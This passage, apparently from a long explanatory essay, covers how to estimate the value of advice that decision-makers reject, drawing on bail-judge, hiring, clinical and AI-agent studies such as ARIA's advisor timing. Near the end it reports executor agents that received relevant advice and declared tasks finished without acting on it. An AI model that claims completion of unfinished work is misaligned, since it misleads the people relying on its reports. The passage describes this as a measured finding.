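Software can log the probability of each recommendation, but the evaluator has to estimate from past choices how likely a clinician is to reject it. Small errors in that estimate can matter. If she puts the chance of following a complex proposal at 20% instead of 25%, each complex proposal that was followed gets a weight of 5 instead of 4. The estimated number of successes then rises from 1,700 to 1,840, and the forgone value from +2 points to +16. In this example she could notice the mistake, because the weights would add up to 2,200 cases instead of 2,000.

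These checks can't reveal a fact that the clinician knew but the log omits. Suppose she rejects scans mainly for patients who can't travel to the hospital, and the notes don't mention travel. The patients who get scans can all reach the hospital, so their good results make the rejected scans look better than they would have been.

Two papers from 2026 address this problem. One studies courts where the researchers could obtain everything the judge saw, and the other examines what an evaluator can conclude without knowing what the decision-maker saw.

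### The triage score

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from a randomised trial in four Utah counties. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, the same risk score as the Dane County trial. In Utah, judges made the first bail decision from files alone, without a hearing. They saw the charges, the police officer's sworn account of the arrest, any criminal records they looked up and, in a random half of cases, the assessment. The researchers obtained the same materials.

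When the judges could see the assessment, they followed its recommendation to release the person without bail in 18.0% of all cases, and rejected that recommendation and imposed cash bail in another 46.1%. Within two years, 11.8% of the first group and 14.8% of the second were rearrested for a new crime. These figures don't show whether rejecting the advice was right, because the judges may have imposed bail on riskier people, and bail itself may have changed what those people did.

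To estimate what would have happened under the other decision, Imai and colleagues assume that the judge's choice is unrelated to the possible outcomes once they account for the recorded facts, the recommendation and whether the judge saw it:

{*Y*(*d*)} ⊥ *D* | *X*, *Z*, *R*

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". If two people have equivalent files and the judge releases only one, the released person's outcome can then stand in for what the other would have done if released. The method also needs overlap, which means every kind of case must have had some chance of receiving each decision.

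The police accounts are free text, which is hard to compare. The researchers ran them through an open language model, extracted its internal numerical representation of each text, and trained a neural network to reduce these representations to the features that predict decisions and outcomes. They then used a doubly robust estimator. Even with complete files, the estimate could be wrong if the reduction lost something important or if a judge remembered a defendant from an earlier case.

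A risk score estimates how likely someone is to be rearrested after release. A triage score also considers what would happen if the judge imposed bail, and so distinguishes four kinds of people:

| Group | Rearrested if released? | Rearrested if given cash bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

Nobody can observe which group a person belongs to, but Imai and colleagues can estimate the average value of a decision rule if the evaluator scores the two possible outcomes separately and adds the scores. Suppose that 20 of 100 people would be rearrested if released and 10 if given cash bail, so bail prevents a net 10 rearrests. If the evaluator counts each bail order as 0.05 of a rearrest, bail for all 100 does harm equal to 5 rearrests and is worth imposing. The evaluator may also add a penalty of 0.1 for each person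 given bail who would not have been rearrested if released. There are 80 such people, so the total harm rises to 13 and it is better to release everyone.

The Utah results also depend on these values, and the researchers report no single verdict on the assessment. In general, the more weight they gave to the harm of cash bail, the more often judges with the assessment did better than judges without it, as expected when the assessment makes judges more lenient. Randomisation alone is enough for that comparison when bail is a yes-or-no decision. Adding the assumption about complete files lets researchers also estimate the value of following every recommendation, including those the judges rejected.

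Few clinics could defend that assumption, because a clinician sees and hears things about the patient that the log doesn't record. It may be easier to defend when the decision-maker is an AI agent and the developer logs its entire input, since the agent then has no other information about the case. Overlap could still fail if the agent nearly always makes the same choice given the same input.

### Algorithmic frontiers

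*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) compares rules that make yes-or-no decisions from recorded facts. It measures each rule's error rate in two groups, such as two racial groups, and the gap between the groups in the share of people who receive a yes. A rule is on the frontier if no other rule improves one of these measures without worsening another.

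Outcomes are often observed only after a yes, a problem called selective labels. Liu and colleagues use inverse propensity weighting to estimate the frontier when the recorded facts explain which outcomes are missing and every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome observed (overlap). They warn that unrecorded "soft information", such as an interview, can invalidate this estimate. Their other method makes no assumption about why outcomes are missing.

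That method tests an existing rule by assuming it was right in every case where the outcome is missing. This is the assumption most favourable to the existing rule, so if another rule still makes fewer errors, it must do so whatever the missing outcomes were.

Suppose a bank has 100 applicants with steady jobs but no credit history. Its current rule is to refuse all such applicants, while a newer advisor recommends lending to all of them. Loan officers follow the advice for 70 applicants and reject it for the other 30. Of the 70 borrowers, 60 repay and 10 default. Even if all 30 refused applicants would have defaulted, the advisor would be right about 60 people and the current rule about 40. If some of the 30 would have repaid, the advisor's lead would be larger. Lending to all 100 is therefore right more often than refusing them all, whatever the officers knew when they chose whom to refuse.

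The result depends on having enough visible outcomes. If officers had lent to only 50 of the 100 and 45 had repaid, the advisor would be correct for at least 45 people, but the current rule could be correct for as many as 55, so we couldn't tell from the log which was better.

In the full method, a single alternative rule has to reduce errors in both groups without widening the gap between them in how often they receive a yes. Liu and colleagues prove that such an alternative exists whenever the existing rule fails their test, and they show how to construct it. The proof covers yes-or-no outcomes, counts both kinds of error equally and requires some visible successes and failures for every kind of case. The paper is a preliminary version and doesn't yet apply the method to real data.

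The loan example also shows how much the estimate depends on the assumption that the records are complete. If the bank's files hold everything the officers saw, and the files of the 30 refused applicants look like those of the 70 borrowers, about 26 of the 30 would have repaid, and most of the rejections were mistakes. Without that assumption, the number who would have repaid could be anywhere from 0 to 30. Lending to everyone still beats refusing everyone, but the officers may have done better than either rule. They were right about the 60 borrowers who repaid and about every refused applicant who would have defaulted, so they beat the advisor if more than 15 of the 30 would have defaulted.

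## Judging rejected advice by comparing decision-makers and by expert review

When one loan officer refuses an application, a more lenient colleague may have lent to someone similar. If applications are assigned to officers at random, repayment of the colleague's extra loans is evidence about whether the refused applicants would have repaid. Researchers have used the same idea to study bail decisions.

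### Lenient and strict judges

Suppose a court divides 2,000 defendants between two judges by lottery. The lenient judge releases 900 of her 1,000, and 90 of them fail, meaning they miss a court date or commit a crime. The strict judge releases 800 of his 1,000, and 76 of them fail. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would and 100 more people, those 100 account for the extra 90 − 76 = 14 failures. So about 14% of the people whom only the strict judge would jail would fail if released, and jailing the other 86% would prevent no failures.

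This subtraction requires both judges to rank people by risk in the same order and to differ only in how much risk they accept, which real judges may not do. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended, did not rise with the judges' release rates, and judges who released similar shares of people had quite different misconduct rates. If the judges had agreed about who was riskiest, the more lenient ones would have released riskier people and had higher misconduct rates.

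### The contraction method

Contraction, which Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed in 2017, doesn't require judges to rank people alike. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used differences between bail judges to compare the judges with an algorithm.

The evaluator starts with the lenient judge's 900 releases, because she knows how all of them turned out. She ranks these people by the algorithm's risk score, then jails the 100 with the highest scores on paper. That leaves 800 releases, as many as the strict judge made, and she compares the failures in the two groups. Suppose 30 of the 100 riskiest people failed:

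| Group | People | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge's releases | 900 | 90 | 10.0% |
| Highest scores, jailed on paper | 100 | 30 | 30.0% |
| Lenient judge's remaining releases | 800 | 60 | 7.5% |
| Strict judge's releases | 800 | 76 | 9.5% |

Both judges started with similar defendants, and both groups now contain 800 releases. Choosing the extra 100 detentions from the lenient judge's releases by risk score led to 16 fewer failures than the strict judge's own choices. No outcome is missing, because the lenient judge actually released everyone whom the evaluator counts as released.

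The comparison depends on cases being assigned to judges by lottery. If the strict judge works nights and sees more violent cases, his higher failure rate may reflect his caseload. The comparison also requires a large sample. With 800 releases on each side, the standard error of the two-point difference is about 1.4 points, so chance could easily explain the difference.

Even with a perfect lottery, the 7.5% reflects the lenient judge's decisions as well as the algorithm's. She had already jailed 100 people, perhaps partly because of something in their files that the algorithm doesn't use. Working alone, the algorithm might release 40 of them, and the log has no outcomes for those 40. The method also can't test any rule that releases more than 90% of defendants, because no judge in the example released that many.

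Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, call contraction a heuristic and work out what can be inferred from differences between decision-makers. They treat the choice of judge as an instrumental variable. This works only if judges differ in how they treat similar people, the assignment of cases is unrelated to any relevant factor missing from the files, and the judge affects the recorded outcome only through the decision.

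To calculate exactly how many of the 1,000 defendants would fail if the court released them all, we must also assume that the unrecorded facts that make judges more likely to disagree about a defendant are unrelated to that defendant's risk. The estimate would then be (90 − 76) / (900 − 800), or 14%, the same number as before but now applied to all defendants. Chen and colleagues consider the assumptions behind such exact answers too strong. Judges probably disagree most about borderline defendants, whose risk differs from everyone else's.

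Without the extra assumption, the evaluator can still bound the number of failures. The strict judge's record is compatible with between 76 and 276 failures among 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge's record narrows the range to between 90 and 190, because only 100 of her defendants' outcomes are missing.

### Clinicians who follow advice more often

A similar comparison can estimate the value lost by rejecting advice. Suppose patients go to whichever of two clinicians is free, and the advisor contradicts each clinician's provisional decision in 1,000 cases. Clinician A follows 700 of the proposals, and 850 of her patients do well. Clinician B follows 400, and 820 of his patients do well. If the clinicians differ only in how readily they follow advice, following 300 more proposals produced 30 more good outcomes, so following each of those proposals raised the chance of a good outcome by an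 average of 10 percentage points.

If A would follow every proposal that B follows, those 10 points are the average value lost when B rejects a proposal that A would accept. The comparison doesn't measure the value of the 300 proposals that both reject. Those may be much worse, since even A, who usually follows advice, rejected them.

Clinician A may also examine patients more carefully or explain treatments better. Such differences are a bigger problem in a clinic than in a bail court, because a clinician also carries out much of the treatment, while a judge usually does little after issuing the order. The evaluator can look for them in cases where the advisor agreed with the provisional decision. If A's patients do better in those cases too, at least some of her advantage comes from something other than following advice.

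### Managers who overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied what happened when 15 firms introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could still hire whom they liked. According to an early draft of the paper, 131 locations began using the test at different times, and the people hired with it stayed about 15% longer.

Nobody knows how long the rejected applicants would have stayed, so the researchers compared managers. Managers who overruled the test more often ended up with worse workers, on average, than managers who chose from similar applicants and followed the test. If managers usually overruled the test because they had learned something useful in an interview, their workers should have been better. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* (2016) reports that test scores identify long-staying workers better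 than managers' discretion does.

Applicants weren't randomly assigned to managers, so the conclusion depends on how similar the applicant pools were. A manager in a town with many competing employers might have to overrule the test to fill her vacancies, and might also lose staff sooner. Length of employment is also only a proxy for the quality of a hire. A manager could reasonably reject someone who would stay for years but do the job badly, and the study's measure would count that against her. The finding concerns managers' average hires, so some of their decisions to overrule the test may have been good.

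### Judges who overrule a risk score

Bail decisions in the mid-Atlantic city provide a better test, because the court's rota assigned judges their cases almost at random within each shift. Angelova and colleagues analysed 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. Before each hearing, the judge received a report that scored the defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detention for people with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16% of cases, and some form of release for everyone else.

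Judges responded to the advice. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention. But judges rejected 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release, or 18% of all recommendations.

A judge might reject advice only because she wants to release more people than the algorithm's designers do. To separate this preference from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 90% of defendants, she is compared with an algorithm that releases the 90% with the lowest scores. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the algorithm does would then have the same misconduct rate, however lenient she was.

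That comparison requires the misconduct rate of everyone with a low enough score, including people whom judges jailed. To estimate this rate for a given cutoff, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate among people below the cutoff against the misconduct rate of those the judge released. They fitted a straight line and read off the misconduct rate at a release rate of 100%. At the lower scores, at least one judge usually released everybody, so the line hardly had to extend beyond the data.

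| Who goes free | Misconduct among released people |
|---|---|
| The people whom judges released (83% of defendants) | 15.9% |
| Everyone (estimated) | 14.7% |
| Everyone the algorithm recommended releasing (estimated) | 13.8% |

The second row is surprising because jailing 17% of defendants should leave a safer group than all defendants combined. On these estimates, the judges as a group jailed people who were less likely than average to commit misconduct.

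Rejecting the algorithm's ranking raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with following the ranking and releasing the same share of defendants. About 90% of judges (standard error 6 points) did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. 69% of judges (standard error 14 points) did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random.

The main result doesn't depend heavily on the assumption of a straight line. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed nothing about the people beyond that point, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. If they had ignored the random assignment and used only best and worst cases for everyone in jail, the share could have been anywhere between 0% and 98%.

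The judges might also have had goals other than reducing misconduct, although the law allows them to consider only misconduct in these decisions. Results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new arrests for violent crimes. Weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society gave 91% instead of 90%.

The study measures what judges gained or lost by departing from the risk scores. It doesn't measure the value of showing the scores, because all of these judges saw them. It also doesn't identify with much confidence which judges belong to the skilled 10%. With about 600 cases each, chance alone gives a judge's misconduct rate a standard error of roughly 1.6 points, compared with an average gap of 2.4. But skill does seem to persist. Judges who did well relative to the algorithm in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the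 second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

The better judges rejected the advice about as often as the others and for similar defendants, so a court couldn't have identified them by how often they rejected it. Experience and political affiliation didn't predict skill either, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the group that probably had more skill.

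### Expert review of rejected proposals

In many organisations, cases don't reach people at random, or one person makes all the decisions. An evaluator can then ask experts to judge a sample of rejected proposals. In Taichung, for example, physicians accepted none of MedGuard's suggestions for about 4,350 flagged prescriptions in a year. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take 725 hours. A random sample of 400 would take about 67 hours and let the evaluator estimate the share of good rejections to within about five percentage points.

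A simple random sample may contain few of the cases that matter most. Suppose a hospital has 4,000 rejected medication alerts, of which 200 warn of dangerous drug combinations and 3,800 are routine. Experts review 200 of each type and approve of 90% of the routine rejections and 50% of the rejections involving dangerous combinations. The plain average of the two approval rates is 70%, but weighting each type by its share of all rejections gives 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 50 = 88%. The hospital should also report the two rates separately, because the 100 bad rejections of alerts about dangerous combinations could do more harm than the estimated 380 bad rejections of routine alerts.

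As with other process measures, the experts see the original notes but not the outcome. Here they also see two plans for each case, in random order and without knowing which came from the advisor. Someone must first rewrite both plans in the same format, because a clinician's "rest, review 1/52" is easy to tell apart from the advisor's three polished paragraphs.

The experts should then grade each plan separately, because asking only whether the rejection was appropriate hides a lot. Here are invented grades for 100 rejections:

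| | Advisor's plan acceptable | Advisor's plan unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician's plan acceptable** | 50 | 30 |
| **Clinician's plan unacceptable** | 12 | 8 |

The clinician's plan was acceptable in 80 of the 100 cases, but in 50 of those the advisor's plan was acceptable too. Rejecting the advice avoided an unacceptable plan in 30 cases and led to an unacceptable plan in 12. In the other 8, neither plan was acceptable. A review that reported only that 80% of rejections were appropriate would not separate the 30 cases where rejection avoided an unacceptable plan from the 50 where either plan was acceptable. The Nairobi panel labelled responses to red alerts only as "justified" or "not justified", which doesn't distinguish these four outcomes.

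A high share of appropriate rejections can also be due more to a poor advisor than to the clinician's good judgment. If 80% of all alerts are needless, a clinician who rejected alerts by flipping a coin would still be right in 80% of her rejections. The evaluator therefore needs grades for some accepted alerts too. If 80% of the rejected alerts were needless but only 30% of the accepted ones were, the clinician could tell needless alerts from useful ones.

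Hiding the source has a drawback, because the clinician may have rejected a proposal for a reason that isn't in the notes. The experts work from the same notes as the advisor, so they may favour its plan only because they lack the same information. In the Kano study, academics who read only the written records saw a much larger improvement from AI advice than did the physicians who had examined the same patients. One solution is for the experts to grade both plans blind, then read the clinician's recorded reason and grade them again. If "no scan appointment before Thursday" changes their verdict on the man with the swollen calf, the advisor lacked a fact it needed.

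### Shared mistakes and expert consistency

Experts with the same training as the decision-maker may make the same mistakes. Suppose clinicians reject 100 proposals and should have accepted 30 of them. If 20 of those 30 involve a danger that the whole profession underestimates, the experts will object to only 10 rejections and report that 90% were appropriate, when the true figure is 70%. Adding more experts of the same kind would make the 90% look more reliable without bringing it closer to 70%.

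Outcomes can reveal some of these mistakes. If a few clinicians followed the kind of proposal that the experts consider needless, and their patients did better than similar patients elsewhere, the experts may be wrong. Laboratory results can also reveal such mistakes, as they did in Kano.

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, examine when agreement between experts deserves trust. Their example is again a child maltreatment hotline, where a model advised staff by predicting whether the child would later be placed outside the home. That is a narrow measure of danger, because a child can be at serious risk in a family that needs help but not separation. A worker who rejects a low score for such a child may be right even if the child stays at home.

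Only one worker assesses each call, so nobody can directly measure whether workers agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues estimate agreement from past decisions. They train a model to predict whether staff would investigate a call, and calculate how much each worker's decisions influence the prediction. Suppose the model is 96% sure that staff would investigate a certain kind of call. The workers probably agree if the prediction depends on the decisions of many of them, but if it depends on those of one worker who takes most of the night calls, the 96% may reflect only her habits.

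De-Arteaga and colleagues' method trains the advisor on experts' decisions where the experts appear to agree, and on observed outcomes elsewhere. They found that in some high-risk calls, staff recognised danger that the recorded outcome didn't fully capture. Their method made the model significantly more precise on these calls. An evaluator who scored the staff only against the recorded outcome would have counted some of their good decisions on these calls as mistakes.

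This remedy is partial because experts can also agree because they share a false belief or prejudice. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can rule this out from the data alone without assuming that the experts care only about the recorded outcome. They suggest checking whether experts treat demographic groups differently in the cases where they are inferred to agree. This check can give grounds for suspicion but can't establish why the experts agree.

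Reviewers can still use agreement among experts to find the right cases to review. In their earlier paper on expert consistency, De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed using such agreement for evaluation when nobody knows whether the experts who agree are correct. For example, if some clinicians accept an alert about a drug combination and others reject it, the clinic can compare their patients' outcomes. If every clinician rejects the alert, the clinic can't make that comparison and needs a trial or reviewers from another specialty.

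A software fault can show whether staff recognise bad advice even when outcomes are missing. For example, a fault might make a hotline's software display the wrong score for some calls, and engineers might later recover the correct scores. Suppose that, among calls displayed with the same high score, staff investigated 80% of those where the score was correct and 60% of those where it was false. If the fault affected calls at random, staff detected some of the errors, presumably from what callers told them, but still investigated most of the calls with falsely high scores.

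### Good and bad reasons to overrule

Studies of rejected advice have different results partly because decision-makers know different things. Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges' extra knowledge helped by building a second algorithm that imitated the judges' release decisions using only the facts available to the original risk score. The more skilled judges did better than their imitation, so whatever else they considered improved their decisions. The less skilled judges did worse than theirs, so they would have done better by consistently applying their usual rules to the risk score's facts alone.

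In a survey, the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the more skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The more skilled judges also ordered treatment or counselling more often as a condition of release. If those conditions reduce misconduct, part of these judges' advantage comes from the conditions rather than from better choices about whom to release.

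Results also depend on the quality of the advice. A clinician who rejects every proposal will be right in 70% of her yes-or-no disagreements with an advisor that is right in 30% of them, but in only 30% of her disagreements with an advisor that is right in 70%. The mid-Atlantic city had developed its risk score locally and updated it several times, so the score was hard to outperform. In Dane County, by contrast, following the algorithm alone would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge imposed.

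Advice can be good on average and still unsuitable for certain cases. Angelova and colleagues cite research on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, that found no measurable justification for most of doctors' departures from guidelines. They also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients did, perhaps because doctors know when a guideline doesn't fit. Both results can be true, since people may depart from different guidelines for different patients.

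An evaluator should therefore separate rejections by direction and by type of case, because a single average would hide that a court handles one kind well and another badly. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected a much larger share of recommendations to detain than of recommendations to release. But the algorithm recommended release so much more often that rejected release recommendations were slightly more numerous, at roughly 3,800 compared with 3,300. Rejecting advice to release someone takes away that person's freedom, while rejecting advice to detain may expose someone else to a crime.

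The timing of rejections can also be informative. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the less skilled judges detained many more of the other defendants with low risk scores, with no detectable change in misconduct rates. A clinic could similarly use its log to check whether clinicians order more scans against the advisor's recommendation in the weeks after a colleague misses a clot.

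## Replaying a decision when the alternative can be run or computed

Judges and clinicians decide each case only once, but an evaluator can give a coding agent the same bug twice, once with advice and once without, and observe an outcome under both *D*(1) and *D*(0). The agent is both the executor, because it does the work, and the decision-maker, because it can follow or ignore the advice.

### The same task with and without advice

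In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, Koyluoglu (2026) uses the term "paired lift" for the average difference in an agent's score on the same tasks with and without advice. Koyluoglu trained a small language model to advise agents without changing the agents themselves. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the advice raised a small agent's success rate from 3.8% to 23.2% on 500 tasks held back from training. The gain was smaller for a commercial research agent, whose score rose from 52.9% to 56.6% on a test of financial questions.

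Using the same tasks on both sides of a comparison keeps differences in task difficulty from adding to the variance. Suppose an agent solves half of its tasks 95% of the time and the other half 25% of the time, so its overall success rate is 60%. If the evaluator used different tasks on each side, the variance of each result would be 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. With the same tasks, only the random variation between runs of the same task remains, and its variance averages about 0.12. She therefore needs about half as many runs to detect a small effect.

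Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent can fix a bug on one run and, by chance, fail on the next. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that a change to an agent's run produces a range of outcomes. The evaluator has to run both versions repeatedly and compare their success rates.

She also can't just pick the best result afterwards. Suppose she tries four kinds of advice on each task, and the agent succeeds half the time with any of them. At least one of the four attempts will succeed on about 94% of tasks, but the agent will succeed only half the time when she reruns the winning advice. Koyluoglu, who ran the executor under several strategies to learn which advice to train on, separates the best recorded score from the score in a new run.

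### Going back to a single step

Running a whole task twice measures the combined effect of all the advice in it. To value one proposal, an evaluator can restart the task partway through. *ReplayRCA* (2026) does this to find out which step made an agent fail. The software repeats every recorded action up to the chosen step and checks that each result matches the recording exactly. It then makes five runs in which it substitutes a different action and lets the agent continue by itself. As a placebo, it makes five more runs from the same step with the original action. *ReplayRCA* calls the difference between the two success rates causal repair.

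The placebo matters because a run may have failed by chance. If an agent would succeed in 40% of fresh attempts from a certain step, a worthless suggestion at that step would appear to fix 40% of failed runs.

If the substituted action is a proposal that the agent rejected, causal repair is the forgone value of that proposal. Suppose the agent succeeds in four of five runs when made to follow the proposal and in two of five when it keeps its own choice. The estimated forgone value is 40 percentage points, with a standard error of about 28. That is too imprecise to tell us much about one proposal, but with similar results for 200 rejected proposals, the standard error of the average would be about 2 points. In the earlier example of 1,000 rejected proposals, the log alone left a range of 100 points.

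An evaluator could also find out which part of a proposal helped by deleting one sentence of it and rerunning the task from that point. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this with an agent's search results, deleting one of ten documents. The evaluator would again need repeated runs, since an agent whose choices are partly random may act differently even when given the same advice.

Replaying a decision requires restoring the conditions in which it was made. An agent can't unsend an email, and a live website may have changed since the first run.

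### Anthropic's advisor tool

On 9 April 2026, Anthropic launched a tool that lets a cheaper model consult a stronger one in the middle of a task. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Advisor tool*, the developer chooses an executor, such as Claude Sonnet 5, and an advisor that is at least as capable, such as Claude Opus 5.5. The executor decides when to call the advisor. Its request is empty because Anthropic's servers automatically send the advisor the developer's instructions, the conversation, the executor's work and its tool results so far. The advisor can't use tools. The servers discard its reasoning and return only the advice, typically 400 to 700 tokens (words or parts of words), and the executor then continues the task.

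Anthropic's launch announcement, *The advisor strategy* (2026), reports gains with Claude Opus 4.6 as the advisor. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 19.7% of 1,266 questions alone and 41.2% with advice. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 programming problems, advice raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 2.7 percentage points and cut the cost per task by 11.9%.

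The second comparison changed more than the advice. According to the announcement's footnotes, Sonnet used extended reasoning when it worked alone, but with the advisor it had reasoning turned off and extra instructions for coding. The 2.7-point difference therefore reflects all three changes, and turning off the reasoning may account for some of the saving. The Haiku result is easier to attribute to the advisor, since reasoning was off in both versions and Haiku didn't have the extra instructions. With so many questions, chance is also very unlikely to explain Haiku's 21.5-point gain.

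In a newer result, Sonnet 5 used Claude Fable 5 as its advisor. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* puts the pair within 10% of Fable 5's score on SWE-bench Pro, at 63% of the price. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports about 92% of Fable 5's score, with roughly one consultation per task. The gain from advice depends on what Sonnet 5 scores alone, which neither figure shows. With the pair at 92%, the advice would add 4 percentage points if Sonnet 5 alone reached 88% of Fable 5's score, or 32 if it reached 60%.

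Customers can't always see what the advisor recommended. Opus 4.8 returns its advice as readable text, but Opus 5.5 returns it encrypted, and only Anthropic's servers can decrypt it for the executor. The customer's log can include when the executor asked for advice, what the call cost and how the task ended, but not *R*. The customer can still estimate *V* by running tasks with and without the tool, but can't review the advice, check whether the executor followed it, or force the executor to follow a proposal it rejected. A customer who needs to do any of these has to choose an advisor that returns readable text, and that advisor may be weaker.

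The documentation also suggests that timing matters. Anthropic says executors tend to call the advisor too rarely on coding tasks. A short reminder to call it raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about 7 percentage points in internal tests. But on tasks where the executor would normally first call the advisor at its seventh turn or later, a reminder at the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, perhaps because the advisor had too little information.

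### ARIA's learned timing

*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the timing of advice. The executor was Google's Gemini 3 Flash with little reasoning, and the advisor was the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro with a lot of reasoning. A separate program, ARIA, decided when to call the advisor. It could do so before each new instruction, when progress stalled, or just before the executor handed in its work.

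ARIA sorts these moments into 24 situations according to how far the task has progressed, whether the latest output showed an error, and whether the executor has already had advice. During training, ARIA sometimes chose at random whether to call the advisor, and recorded whether the task succeeded. It subtracted a penalty from the score for each call, equal to about 0.03 of a solved task on the programming benchmark. After about 150 training runs, ARIA switched to a fixed rule of taking whichever option had the higher average score in each situation.

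They then tested ARIA on new tasks from three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified supplied 50 bugs from real software projects, Terminal-Bench 2.1 supplied 50 command-line tasks, and τ²-bench supplied 40 customer service tasks for a telephone company, with a simulated customer. Each task ran three times, with at most four calls to the advisor. These are the main results on SWE-bench Verified:

| When the executor received advice | Calls per task | Tasks solved | Cost of 50 tasks | Gap recovered |
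|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 18.0% | $11.48 | 0% |
| At random moments | 2.53 | 28.0% | $17.33 | 23% |
| When the agent system's own coordinating model asked | 0.41 | 29.3% | $15.77 | 26% |
| At every opportunity, up to four | Up to 4 | 34.0% | $21.39 | 36% |
| By a fixed rule: start, end and stalls | 2.75 | 41.3% | $21.50 | 53% |
| When ARIA chose | 2.78 | 48.0% | $22.09 | 68% |
| Advisor did the whole task itself | None | 62.0% | $45.90 | 100% |

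The last column is the performance gap recovered, which measures how far advice lifts the executor towards the advisor's own success rate:

performance gap recovered = (success with advice − executor alone) / (advisor alone − executor alone)

For ARIA, this is (48 − 18) / (62 − 18) = 30/44, or 68.2%. It was 44.4% on Terminal-Bench and 80.6% on τ²-bench.

The percentage of the gap recovered depends partly on how well the advisor does the task itself, so it is not the value of advice. On SWE-bench Verified, that value, *V*, is the 30 points in the numerator of the 68.2%. A gain of 8 points recovers 80% of a 10-point gap but only 20% of a 40-point gap. When the gap is small, a few lucky runs can change the percentage a lot.

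A company can also easily recover part of the gap by paying to send some tasks straight to the stronger model. Sowietzki and colleagues therefore subtract the share of the extra cost a method uses from the share of the gap it recovers. ARIA used (22.09 − 11.48) / (45.90 − 11.48), or 30.8%, of the extra cost of giving every task to the advisor. Spending the same money on sending randomly selected tasks to the advisor would have recovered about 30.8% of the gap, so ARIA recovered about 37 percentage points more. ARIA had the largest surplus of any method on this benchmark and on the other two.

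### Timing, volume and uptake

The models and the form of the advice stayed the same, so comparing the rows can separate the reasons why advice helps. Advice at random moments raised success from 18% to 28%, so even randomly timed advice helped. ARIA called the advisor about as often and its success rate was 20 percentage points higher, which is the estimated benefit of choosing the moments well. Random timing produced 9% fewer calls, so the comparison isn't exact. But with a penalty high enough that ARIA made only 1.55 calls per task, it still solved 29.3%, slightly more than random timing did with 2.53 calls.

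More than half of ARIA's calls for advice on SWE-bench Verified came just before the executor submitted its work. An agent that asked at every opportunity would often have used its four calls before then, since tasks had nearly six opportunities on average, judging by the rate the researchers used to match random timing to ARIA. This helps explain why constant advice did worse. When the researchers raised the limit to ten calls, constant advice solved 54.7% of tasks, more than ARIA did, but it used nearly twice as many calls and cost about $28. Good timing therefore matters most when advice is expensive or limited.

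The training data point to the same moment, just before the end. Because ARIA had logged the probability of each random choice, Sowietzki and colleagues could use inverse propensity weighting to estimate the effect of a call in each situation. When the output showed no error and the executor had received no earlier advice, a call just before the end raised success by an estimated 54 points (95% interval 15 to 85). Of 35 such intervals, 11 excluded zero, while about two would be expected to do so by chance if calls never had an effect.

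In one situation, whether advice appeared to help depended on which outcome was measured. When the executor had met an error after earlier advice, asking for advice again lowered the chance that the next step would run cleanly by 35 percentage points, but raised the chance of success on the whole task by an estimated 23 points (interval −3 to 46). The advice may have started extra work that produced errors before it helped complete the task.

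Getting advice followed is a separate problem, as it is with people. Sowietzki and colleagues used a language model to classify the main cause of each failure. With ARIA, 58% of the remaining failures on SWE-bench Verified came from ignored advice, compared with 16% under random timing. The share rose partly because ARIA had prevented many other failures, but the number of failures from ignored advice also rose, from about 17 of 150 runs to about 45. People who checked a sample confirmed that the executor had received relevant advice and declared the task finished without acting on it.

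Adding those 45 runs to ARIA's successes would probably overstate what following the advice could achieve. ARIA would then have solved 78% of tasks, well above the 62% that the advisor solved by itself, so some of the ignored advice was probably wrong or too incomplete to fix the problem. The researchers could check by restarting those runs at the point of the advice and making the executor follow it, but the study didn't include this test. The classification is also uncertain because the advisor itself, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made it. Human checkers agreed with it in 35 of 40 cases overall, but in only 7 of the 10 ARIA cases.

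### Fifty tasks, three times each

The study's test sets are small, and running each task three times doesn't make up for that. ARIA's success rate on SWE-bench Verified had a standard deviation of 3.5 points across the three rounds, but this measures only how much the results vary when the same 50 tasks are rerun. A different 50 tasks might have favored another method.

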